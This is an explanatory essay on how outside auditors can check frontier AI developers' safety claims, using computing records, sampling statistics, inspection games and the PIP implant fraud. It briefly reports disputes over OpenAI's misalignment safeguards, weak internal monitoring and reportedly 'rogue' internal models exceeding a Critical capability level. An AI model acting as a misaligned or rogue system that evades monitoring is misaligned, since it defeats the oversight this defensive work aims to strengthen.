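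Computing records can reveal a model that never appeared in the access logs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how outsiders should audit AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that gaps in a company's account of its computing use may mean that the company doesn't fully understand its own activities or that it is trying to mislead the auditor.

Computing records are good at exposing a large secret training run but poor at ruling out small changes. A company running 10,000 chips all year has 87.6 million chip-hours. If listed work accounts for 84 million and idle time for another 2.6 million, one million remain unexplained. That is only 1.1% of the total, but it is enough for 200 small rounds of extra training at 5,000 chip-hours each.

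Sometimes an auditor has only two incomplete lists. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and their method works here:

estimated total = (items on list A × items on list B) ÷ items on both

Suppose another developer lists 20 internal changes, and its help-desk tickets mention 15, of which 12 are on the list. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. The two sources together contain 23 different changes, so about two are probably missing from both. The method assumes that a change's appearing in one source doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. A secret project will tend to be missing from both, which makes the estimate too low.

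### Examining the wrong thing

An auditor with a complete list of a company's models can still reach a wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a part, or a simplified version, as if it were enough to judge the whole, and they describe four ways this happens.

Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and assuming it is typical. Developers also have experimental models, preview versions for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The example developer made 180 public changes and 20 internal ones, so an auditor could examine 90% of the changes without seeing an internal model. Testing and reporting on the two groups separately avoids this problem.

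Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. Staff might relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. The auditor's findings then describe a system that customers no longer use. To detect this, the auditor can record the settings during testing and compare them with the live product's settings, both at that time and later.

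It can be hard to say what has changed in an AI system, so it is safer to define a change by what users can now do than by the name of the underlying model. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for its Gemini 3 Pro model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that a spokesperson said the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that new model. The inference may be wrong, but an auditor could see that performance had risen without knowing which model Deep Think used.

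Another error is to assume that safe components make a safe system. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat but can still contribute to harm when software links many of its actions together. Strong controls can also make a worrying model fairly safe. Separate reviews of the model, the filters and the tools therefore don't show whether the whole system is safe, so at least one of the auditor's claims should be about the assembled system.

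The fourth error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave the stored model weights or the training systems exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen, and they suspect there are many unknown cases.

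One proposed solution is to make the whole company the main subject of an audit, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This needs much more access than a review of one product, and an auditor who is entitled only to "materials", as in Illinois, may not get it. A narrower audit is still useful if its conclusion is equally narrow. For example, the finding that "the committee reviewed all 180 public changes" can be true and valuable, as long as nobody shortens it to "the company reviews its models".

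### The dispute over OpenAI's framework

Some clauses have two plausible readings, and whether the developer complied depends on which one is used. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2026 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached it but could not rule it out.

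For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. If it had not, the company may have broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

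In the model's system card, OpenAI had called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

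Critics rejected this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

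On the text alone, the critics have the better case. In the relevant row of the framework's table, the condition about autonomy appears in the column that describes risks, but not in the column that lists required safeguards. OpenAI's reading still has some basis, because the safeguards exist to reduce those risks. Ten months earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already called the framework unclear on this point. It said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but that autonomy might be the crucial condition.

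The critics' and OpenAI's readings of the framework are closer than their argument suggested. The framework allows a developer to argue that a misaligned model would be safe because it cannot act autonomously. If the critics are right, OpenAI could have made that argument in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI held that the framework did not require these safeguards because the model lacked autonomy. The spokesperson said the Safety Advisory Group had considered the model's autonomy, so the critics could object only to the lack of a full written case that the safeguards were sufficient.

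That case would have been hard to write because OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and that its internal monitoring was not adequate for such a report. OpenAI also treated the cybersecurity capability as present because it could not rule it out, but treated autonomy as absent because the substitute tests had not shown it. An auditor would need to know beforehand how uncertainty would be handled for each capability.

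The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. By July there was another dispute over the same framework. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder argued that an internal OpenAI model appeared to have reached "Critical", the higher level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). One definition of that level involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The framework gives no number for "many", so people who agreed about what the model had done could still disagree about its level.

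### Fixing the interpretation first

An auditor should settle such questions in writing before seeing any results, because afterwards everyone knows which reading favours the developer. Suppose that only 12 of the example developer's 20 internal changes were to models that more than 50 employees could use, and the auditor found three unreviewed changes, all among the other eight. Under the agreed definition, the deviation rate for internal changes is 3 in 20, or 15%. If the developer could now drop the limit on unsupervised work, only the 12 changes would count and the rate would be zero.

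For each unclear term, the auditor should record in a note the plausible readings, the one chosen and the reason. The auditor should also record how inconclusive evidence will be treated, such as whether an untested capability counts as present. The developer can comment, but the auditor should decide. For an Illinois audit, the auditor can also specify how many deviations would rule out a verdict of "substantially complied", and which single deviation would rule it out on its own.

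When two readings of a clause remain plausible, the auditor can collect evidence for the broader one and report the result under both. If the report needs a single verdict, there is a good argument for using the stricter reading. The developer wrote the clause and could easily have clarified it before the release, so accepting its preferred reading would reward vague drafting. Developers may respond by promising less, but an auditor can reduce that risk by accepting any clarification the developer published before the conduct in question, even if it weakens the rule.

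The note must also identify which version of the framework applied on each date. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but its *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September it was still using the existing version to classify Astra as Critical. Illinois will give developers 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it, according to Levi and colleagues. A model released during those 30 days could therefore fall under a rule that the public had not yet seen. The auditor should ask for internal records showing when the change took effect and judge each release by the version in force on its release date.

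## How many items to examine, and what a clean sample shows

Once an auditor has a complete list of items and a written definition of a deviation, the number of items to examine depends mainly on the tolerable deviation rate and the detection probability the auditor chooses. The tolerable deviation rate is the highest share of deviations at which the auditor would still accept the claim. The detection probability is the chance that the audit finds at least one deviation if the true rate is that high. The simplest calculation assumes that the auditor picks items at random and recognises every deviation in the sample. Real auditors miss some, so the calculation gives minimum sample sizes.

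### Large populations

Suppose a developer's staff approved many thousands of requests for access to model weights in a year, and 5% of the approvals broke the rules. The chance that a randomly chosen approval is sound is 0.95. The chance that two are both sound is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that n are all sound is 0.95 to the power of n. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of seeing no deviations needs this last figure to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

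n = ln(risk) ÷ ln(1 − rate)

For a tolerable rate of 5%, ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. For a rate of 1%, the auditor needs 299. At 95% detection, dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same results (60 and 300) without a calculator.

| Deviation rate | 80% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
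| 5% | 32 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 80 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 161 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% makes the sample only about 50% larger, while lowering the tolerable rate from 5% to 1% makes it five times as large.

### Small populations

The example developer made only 200 model changes, so its auditor needs to examine fewer than 59. Each sound change the auditor examines raises the share of deviations among the rest. If ten of the 200 are deviations, the chance that the first change is sound is 190 in 200. The chance that the next one is also sound is 189 in 199, and so on. Multiplying the first 51 of these fractions gives a 4.9% chance of missing every deviation, so 51 changes are enough for 95% detection. With 50, the chance of a miss would be 5.2%.

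Nuclear inspectors use a formula that avoids the long multiplication. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the sample size as

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

rounded up. N is the number of items, d is the number of deviations the inspector wants to be able to catch, and b is the accepted chance of missing all of them. The reasoning is that each deviation escapes if it falls in the unexamined part of the population, which has a chance of 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a chance of roughly (1 − n/N) to the power of d, and setting this equal to b gives the formula.

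For ten deviations among 200 changes, the formula gives a sample size of 52, one more than necessary. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula uses an approximation of the exact chance of selecting at least one defective item. In the example developer's cases below, the approximate and exact sample sizes differ by at most one.

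| Deviations among 200 changes | Rate | Exact sample for 95% detection | Inspectors' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 27 | 28 |
| 10 | 5% | 51 | 52 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 90 | 91 |
| 2 | 1% | 155 | 156 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 190 | 190 |

A 5% deviation rate among the developer's 20 internal changes means one deviation. An auditor who examines n of the 20 has an n-in-20 chance of including it, so a 95% chance of detection requires examining 19. Examining the last one adds little work, so the auditor should examine all 20 and know the answer for certain.

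Once a population is large, its size has little effect on how many items the auditor needs to examine. If 5% of items are noncompliant, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes a sample of 45 from a population of 100, 57 from 1,000 and 59 from a million. A developer therefore can't fairly object that 59 items are too few to judge a million approvals, provided the auditor chose them at random from the whole million.

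### Choosing the tolerable rate

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor who relies mainly on the sample might tolerate a violation rate of 5% or less. If other tests also provide evidence, 10% or more may be reasonable. Financial auditors can tolerate such rates partly because a broken rule often does no damage. For example, a payment without the required signature may still be genuine.

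Some AI safety requirements are like this. An engineer who approves an access request a day late probably hasn't endangered anybody. But a tolerable rate of 5% would mean accepting the example developer's claim even if nearly ten model changes a year had skipped review, and one of those changes could involve the company's most capable model.

The IAEA avoids this problem by starting from the harm. Its inspectors work out how many items someone would have to empty to obtain a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one nuclear explosive. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity for this kind of fuel is 75 kg, so someone would have to empty 15 assemblies, and d is 15. The inspectors want a 50% chance of detection,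 which by the formula requires measuring five assemblies.

The detection probability that inspectors aim for also depends on how dangerous the material is. According to Geist, it is 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% for less dangerous material, and 20% for checks of the seals on that material.

An AI auditor can ask the same question about how many deviations it would take to cause serious harm. It might take dozens of late access approvals, but a single improper release of a highly capable model could be enough. Sampling is almost useless in that case, because the table for 200 changes shows that an auditor would have to examine 190 of them for a 95% chance of finding the one deviation.

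The inspectors' formula assumes that all items have the same mass. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* notes that nuclear items vary in mass, and considers the case where someone takes material from as few items as possible. Model changes vary much more than fuel assemblies do. A revised refusal message and a new flagship model each count as one change, so an auditor should group changes by similar risk and calculate a sample size for each group.

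### The published rules

None of the main sampling standards was written for AI safety, but they show how much sampling experienced auditors consider enough. Illinois also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards.

In a worked example from the PCAOB with a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may accept the claim, while two or more deviations may be too many. The PCAOB leaves a single deviation to the auditor's judgement. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international sampling standard, defines the tolerable rate but doesn't set a figure for it. The auditor must choose a sample large enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion "to an acceptably low level".

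The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives more specific guidance in its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026). For tests of an organisation's controls, the manual has a table based on a 5% tolerable rate and 90% confidence. GAO considers 90% sufficient because its auditors usually learn more about the controls from other tests. For tests of compliance with a law or contract, GAO suggests 80% confidence if the organisation's compliance controls work and 95% if they do not.

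| Rule | Tolerable rate | Confidence | Items examined | Deviations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, worked example | 5% | Not stated | 60 | 0 |
| FRC | Auditor decides | Auditor decides | Auditor decides | Auditor decides |
| GAO, tests of controls | 5% | 90% | 45, 78, 105, 132 or 158 | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 respectively |
| GAO, compliance tests where controls work | 5% | 80% | 32 | 0 |
| GAO, compliance tests where controls do not work | 5% | 95% | 58 | 0 |

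The sample of 58 in the last row is one fewer than the formula gives, and provides 94.9% confidence. GAO's figures are for populations of more than 5,000, and GAO says a smaller population makes little difference unless the sample would exceed a tenth of it. The example developer's sample would exceed a tenth, so the exact calculation is worth doing.

GAO allows the 32-item sample only when the auditor already has evidence that the organisation's own checks work. Someone auditing a frontier AI developer for the first time will rarely have that evidence, and until they do, a 95% confidence level is the better choice.

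### When a deviation turns up

Suppose the auditor examines 51 of the 200 changes and finds one that went out before the committee had reviewed it. The developer promised to review every change, so its claim is already false as written. The auditor still can't be sure how common such failures are.

One deviation in 51 suggests about four among the 200. But if there were ten, a sample of 51 would still have a 23% chance of containing one or none. The auditor can be 95% confident only that there are no more than 16, which is 8% of all changes. The sample no longer supports the claim that fewer than 5% are deviations.

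The auditor should finish the sample even after finding deviations. GAO requires this in compliance tests because the remaining items help show how widespread the problem is.

Next, the auditor looks for the cause. Perhaps the unreviewed change went out during a public holiday, when nobody was available to call a meeting. The FRC suggests that if deviations share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor can examine every item with that feature, which here would mean every change made on a holiday. If an engineer bypassed the committee on purpose, the PCAOB expects the auditor to consider the implications more broadly than for an ordinary mistake.

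Developers will often say that a deviation was a one-off. The FRC allows an auditor to treat a deviation as an "anomaly" only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after the auditor has done extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected. If a developer says a release went ahead without a required meeting because of a holiday, the explanation may be plausible, but it doesn't meet that test. Even an auditor who has examined every other holiday release, and confirmed that a meeting can now be held on any day, still knows little about failures with other causes.

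Under all three standards, the auditor counts a sampled change as a deviation if the developer can't produce the minutes for it and the auditor finds no other way to check it, although the PCAOB qualifies this with "ordinarily". Without this rule, a developer could improve its result by losing the files that show deviations. If the test doesn't apply to a sampled item, for example because staff cancelled the change before release, the auditor replaces the item with another.

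When an auditor finds a single deviation, the FRC lists a larger sample among the options, but GAO says that expanding a sample is "usually not appropriate" unless the auditor planned for it. The arithmetic supports GAO, because an unplanned extension raises the chance of wrongly accepting the developer's claim. An auditor who had planned from the start to accept one deviation would have needed 78 changes for 95% detection. Suppose instead that the auditor accepts a clean sample of 51, but after one deviation examines 27 more and accepts if those are clean. If ten changes were deviations, the chance of wrongly accepting the claim would be 7.6%, not 5%, because the developer gets two chances to pass. Each further unplanned extension would raise it again.

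If the auditor made no such plan, the honest course is to reject the claim that deviations are below the tolerable rate, though this doesn't prove that the rate is above it. The auditor can then ask the developer to review all 200 changes, as the FRC suggests in similar cases, and check the developer's work. With a population of only 200, the auditor could also examine the other 149 changes to determine whether the rate is tolerable.

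### Fixed and sequential samples

A sample that allows no deviations is the smallest possible, but it often fails developers with good records. If two of the 200 changes are deviations, a rate of 1%, a sample of 51 has a 45% chance of including at least one and failing the developer. The sample of 78 that allows one deviation would fail the same developer 15% of the time.

A two-stage plan gives most of this benefit for less work. The auditor could examine 60 changes and accept the claim if all are sound. If exactly one is a deviation, the auditor examines 22 more and accepts the claim if those are all sound. Otherwise, the auditor rejects it. Because the second stage is planned from the start, the chance of wrongly accepting a developer with ten deviations stays just under 5%. ISO (2022) publishes two-stage plans for audits in its standard 28596, and prefers them to single samples where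 inspection is expensive or where the delay of a possible second sample doesn't matter. Delay may well matter under the Illinois Act, since a developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises.

Election officials extend this idea in risk-limiting audits. They draw paper ballots at random, compare them with the announced result, and stop once the evidence for that result is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit, often 5%, is the highest chance that the audit would confirm the result if it were wrong.

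Checking the evidence after every ballot creates the same problem as an unplanned extension, because each check is another chance to stop when the sample looks favourable by luck. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes methods that keep the total risk within the limit however often officials check. Officials can also stop sampling at any point and count every ballot, which never increases the risk.

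One such method, a version of the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, suits the example developer. After examining each change, the auditor calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be if two of the 200 changes were deviations than if ten were. A sound change raises this ratio slightly and a deviation lowers it a lot. The auditor accepts the claim when the ratio reaches 20. If there are ten deviations, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the risk limit is 5%. According to *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019), Wald's test requires the smallest sample of any test with the same error limits when only two results are possible.

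| Deviations found so far | Changes the auditor must examine before accepting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 114 |
| 3 or more | All 200 |

If the auditor examines all 200, no sampling uncertainty remains, and the auditor simply compares the true rate with the tolerable one.

| Plan | Changes examined if all are sound | Chance of accepting with 10 deviations | Chance of failing with 2 deviations |
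|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, none allowed | 51 | 4.9% | 45% |
| Fixed, one allowed | 78 | 4.9% | 15% |
| Two-stage | 60 | 4.9% | 16% |
| Sequential | 61 | 5% at most | 0% |

The sequential plan is the fairest to a developer with few deviations, and if there are no deviations, it requires examining only ten more items than the smallest fixed sample. Its drawback is that nobody knows in advance how long the audit will take. The contract therefore has to guarantee access to all 200 sets of records, even though the auditor may need only 61. The auditor should put all 200 changes in a random order at the start and work down the list.

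Waudby-Smith and colleagues stress that a risk-limiting audit depends on a trustworthy paper record of the votes. An AI auditor depends in the same way on the committee's minutes. If somebody forged the minutes, the ratio will reach 20 as quickly as it would with genuine ones.

### What a clean sample leaves open

If all 51 sampled changes are sound, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that fewer than ten of the 200 are deviations. If there were ten or more, at least 95% of such samples would have included at least one. This is different from a 95% chance that the developer complies, which also depends on what else the auditor knows about the company.

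A clean sample also doesn't show that there are no deviations. If three of the 200 changes had skipped review, 41% of samples of 51 would still be clean. Many readers will take "we found no deviations" to mean that there were none, so an auditor who writes this should add how many items they examined and what deviation rate the sample could rule out.

The result covers only the kinds of item that the auditor sampled. A random sample of 51 from all 200 changes would contain only about five internal ones. If four of the 20 internal changes (20%) were deviations and every public change was sound, the sample would miss all four 30% of the time.

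Under the FRC's rule, results from one group of items apply only to that group. To reach a conclusion about both groups, the auditor can examine all 20 internal changes and 50 of the 180 public ones. That takes 70 items instead of 51. It gives certainty about the internal changes and a 95% chance of finding at least one noncompliant public change if 5% of them are noncompliant.

The most serious limitation of a clean random sample is that it can miss a single catastrophic lapse. Suppose the committee properly reviewed 199 of 200 changes but never saw the one that gave a model the ability to help design a biological weapon. A random sample of 51 changes would miss that one 74.5% of the time. Random samples measure how often deviations occur, so they are as likely to miss a single catastrophic deviation as a single trivial one.

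### When not to sample

Auditors sample because examining everything costs too much. The PCAOB says that if the cost and time saved don't justify the uncertainty from sampling, the only alternative is to examine all of the data. For much of an AI safety audit, the savings don't justify it. A developer might release twelve models in a year, and knowing whether it assessed each one is worth a few more weeks of reading.

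In larger populations, the auditor should examine every item that could do serious harm on its own and sample only from the rest. The PCAOB recommends examining all items for which the auditor can't justify the risk of missing a problem. For the example developer, these would include every change to its most capable model. Auditors may also pick out items that look suspicious, but GAO notes that the results of testing them apply only to the items tested.

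Computers can remove the need to sample for some tests. If the developer keeps the committee's decisions and the system log of first use in a database, the auditor can compare the dates for all 200 changes in an afternoon and find every late review in the records. The auditor would then need a sample only for the slower work of reading the minutes to see what the committee discussed.

Some requirements have no population to sample from. For example, a developer has either published its framework or not, and it has one set of rules about who may overrule the safety committee. The PCAOB says that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that leave no documents or that depend mainly on dividing duties between people. To check that the person who builds a model cannot also approve its release, an auditor would look at who holds which permissions and then ask someone who built a model to try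 to approve it.

Sampling from the developer's list also can't reveal items missing from it. The PCAOB's remedy is to sample from a different source that would include them, such as the access logs.

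## Choosing items the developer cannot predict

A large sample proves little if the developer knows in advance what it will contain. Suppose a standard has 20 clauses and a developer fails to meet four of them. An auditor who tests five clauses at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one failure, and one who tests ten has a 96% chance. But if the auditor announces the five clauses a month ahead, the developer can fix any failures among them and may get a clean report. On average, only one of the four failures would be among those five, so the other three would probably remain.

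Developers can often predict which items an auditor will choose, even if the auditor doesn't announce them, for example if the auditor tests the same clauses every year or always asks for the latest three months of records. In Illinois, the audit report must describe the auditor's methodology, so a developer will know any fixed selection rule by the second audit.

### Random, risk-based and mixed selection

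Suppose six of the example developer's 200 model changes skipped the safety committee's review, and all six were among the 20 internal changes. A random sample of 51, the size calculated earlier for catching ten deviations, would miss all six 17% of the time.

In risk-based selection, the auditor picks the items most likely to be deviations or to cause harm. An auditor who suspects the internal changes could examine all 20 of them, plus 31 public changes chosen at random. This sample also has 51 changes, and it includes all six deviations.

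The advantage disappears if the developer learns of the plan, because it could then review every internal change properly and skip six public reviews instead. The auditor would miss all six 32% of the time. If the auditor also chose the 31 public changes by a known rule, such as "the largest models first", the developer could skip reviews only for smaller models and always avoid detection.

| How the auditor selects 51 changes | Chance of missing all six if they are internal | Chance of missing all six if they are public |
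|---|---|---|
| 51 at random from all 200 | 17% | 17% |
| All 20 internal, 31 public at random | 0% | 32% |
| All 20 internal, 31 public by a known rule | 0% | Up to 100% |
| 10 internal at random, 41 public at random | 0.5% | 21% |

The simple random sample doesn't use what the auditor knows, but the developer can't lower its own chance of being caught. The plan in the last row is a compromise that covers both groups, examining half of the internal changes and less than a quarter of the public ones. The larger plan described earlier, with all 20 internal changes and 50 public ones, would miss all six public deviations only 14% of the time.

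How an auditor should choose items depends on why deviations happen. The audit plan doesn't affect where honest mistakes occur, so an auditor who expects mistakes should look where they are most common. A developer that cuts corners on purpose will do so where it expects nobody to look. First-time auditors rarely know which kind of developer they have. They should examine the items that could do serious harm and sample the rest at random, so that every item has some chance of selection.

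In stratified sampling, an auditor divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. The auditor has to allow for the different sampling rates when estimating how common deviations are. Suppose an auditor following the plan in the last row of the table finds three deviations among the ten internal changes sampled and none among the 41 public ones. The estimate is then six deviations among all 20 internal changes, which is 3% of all 200 changes. Dividing three by 51 gives 5.9%, which is too high because the auditor sampled a much larger share of the internal changes than of the public ones.

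### When breaking the rules still pays

Economists study this kind of contest as an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the simplest version, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. An inspection doesn't always catch a violator, so a violator's chance of being caught is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that it succeeds.

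A developer that cares only about money, and keeps what it gained even if caught, will comply when

chance of being caught × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

If skipping a review saves $600,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the chance of being caught has to be at least 60%.

Illinois's penalties do badly on this test. Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the bill that became the Act, caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. A random sample of 51 has an 83% chance of catching at least one of the six skipped reviews, so the expected penalty is at most about $830,000. A company at the Act's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. If skipping the reviews let it launch a model a week early, and the model raised revenue by a tenth, it would gain about $960,000. A company with $10 billion in revenue would gain about $19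 million. If detection were certain, the $1 million maximum would be barely enough to deter the smaller company. No improvement in auditing would deter the larger one, whose gain is about 19 times the maximum.

Section 25 doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court could treat the six skipped reviews as six violations. The maximum penalty would then be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other five, or $16 million in total. That would easily deter the smaller company but still not the larger one. It would also give an auditor who finds one skipped review a good reason to look for the rest.

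The real expected penalty is lower than in these sums, because the Attorney General has to sue and win, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. But the sums also leave out that a published report of skipped safety reviews could drive away customers and lead other regulators to investigate.

Higher fines may also deter less than expected, because inspectors respond to them by inspecting less. According to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), each player's behaviour in equilibrium depends entirely on the other player's payoffs. If an inspection costs a fifth of what a successful one is worth to the inspector, companies break the rule a fifth of the time, whatever the fine. If the fine triples, inspectors visit a third as often and companies break the rule at the same rate. This prediction assumes perfectly rational players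 who randomise on purpose, which few companies do. Even so, an auditor who does less work because the penalties seem severe risks cancelling out their deterrent effect.

An inspector can avoid this trap by committing to a random plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic problem in which an inspector spreads a few visits over many periods and the company knows how many are left. If the inspector can commit to the right random strategy, the company obeys the law while any visits remain. After the last visit, the company no longer risks being caught.

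Suppose an auditor has three surprise visits to make in a year and makes the third in June. The developer then has six months with no risk of another. The auditor could instead hold a private draw every month, with a one-in-four chance of a visit. This still averages three visits a year, but a visit is possible in every month. The drawback is an uneven workload. About 3% of years would have no surprise visit, and about one in six would have five or more.

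### Learning about several claims from one check

An auditor who uses the developer's statements to decide what to check can sometimes learn about the unchecked claims too. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) studied someone who wants to look good on several qualities and an examiner who can verify only one. Their example is a firm that can test a job candidate's maths or coding, but not both.

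The same idea works for a developer that claims one score for testing its models and another for securing them. Suppose the true scores are 6 and 2, and customers care only about the total. The auditor checks one of the two scores, picked at random with probability proportional to its claimed value. If the claimed value of that score is false, customers treat both scores as zero.

An honest developer gets credit for 8. If it claims 6 for security, its claimed total is 12, and the auditor is equally likely to check either score. Half the time it gets credit for 12 and half the time it gets nothing, for an average of 6. If it claims 18 for security, its claimed total is 24, but the auditor checks security three times out of four, so the average is again 6. A bigger lie makes the auditor more likely to check security, which exactly cancels the extra credit. The developer does best by telling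 the truth, so the auditor learns both scores from a single check.

The result depends on the auditor knowing what customers value and on the check revealing the exact score. In the general model, the auditor also commits to the checking rule in advance. Customers are assumed to think the worst of a developer caught lying, though Carroll and Egorov show that a milder reaction can also work with different checking probabilities. If checks are slightly inaccurate, the simple scheme fails because an honest developer can look like a liar. In a worked example with a small amount of error, they found that a different scheme, in which the person being examined proposes the checking probabilities, still reveals almost everything.

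Whether one check is enough depends mostly on how the qualities combine. One check can be enough when the qualities add up, or when being good at one makes the other less important. For example, if either of two safeguards would stop an attack on its own, the auditor only has to check the one the developer claims is stronger. One check is not enough when each quality is worth more if the other is also strong, most clearly in a system that is only as good as its weakest part.

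Compliance verdicts usually belong to that harder case, since a developer complies fully only if it meets every clause. If there are two clauses and the auditor can check only one, the auditor would always have to check the second to stop a developer that meets only the first from lying. The auditor would also always have to check the first to stop a developer that meets only the second, so one check can't stop both.

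A liar in Carroll and Egorov's model loses all credit but pays no fine, so adding a penalty can make up for the missing checks. Suppose a developer claims to meet 20 clauses but fails one, and an auditor tests five at random. The developer has a three-in-four chance of a favourable verdict and a one-in-four chance of losing it and paying a penalty. Lying stops being profitable only if the penalty is at least three times what the verdict is worth.

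### How more checking can reveal less

People who can check more claims can end up knowing less, because others change their behaviour in response. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who can buy AI help with written applications. Employers can also ask for evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, but only up to a limit. If that limit were 1 on Vaccari's scale, strong applicants could prove their ability by the trial alone.

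In one example, 95% of applicants are strong. When the limit is zero, the AI company earns most by helping strong applicants. Weak applicants don't find it worthwhile to match the resulting applications, so employers can tell the two groups apart. When a rule raises the limit to at least 0.9, strong applicants need less help, so the company earns more by helping weak applicants imitate them. Everyone then submits the same evidence, and employers learn nothing about who is strong. At a limit of 1 or more, employers can tell the groups apart again.

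*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about public statements. When checking becomes easier for a large audience, the speaker's best response is to release less precise information.

Both responses are easy to imagine in AI safety, although neither model is about audits and Vaccari's result depends on particular parameter values. Companies that sell compliance software could design it around whatever auditors have started to check, and developers could replace exact promises with vague ones. An auditor can watch for vaguer promises by comparing each year's framework with the previous year's and listing the testable promises that have disappeared.

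### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold about 300,000 breast implants worldwide. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that about three-quarters of its implants contained a cheap silicone gel that no regulator had approved. European law required an outside body to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP appointed the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. Illinois AI developers will also choose their own auditors.

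*The great French breast implant scandal*, a Reuters investigation (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012), reports that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory every year and gave ten days' notice, as European guidelines recommended. Before each visit, workers removed evidence of the cheap silicone and prepared a set of documents that didn't mention it. Mas, PIP's founder, told police that workers had hidden the materials since 1997. The approved gel cost seven times as much, and investigators estimated that PIP saved nearly €1.2 million in 2009 alone by not using it.

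The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* records that TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the breast implant maker PIP between 1998 and 2008, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland replies in *PIP breast implants* that PIP gave the auditors complete documentation for the approved gel and systematically hid every sign of the unapproved one. Both accounts can be true, because PIP had ten days to prepare what the auditors examined.

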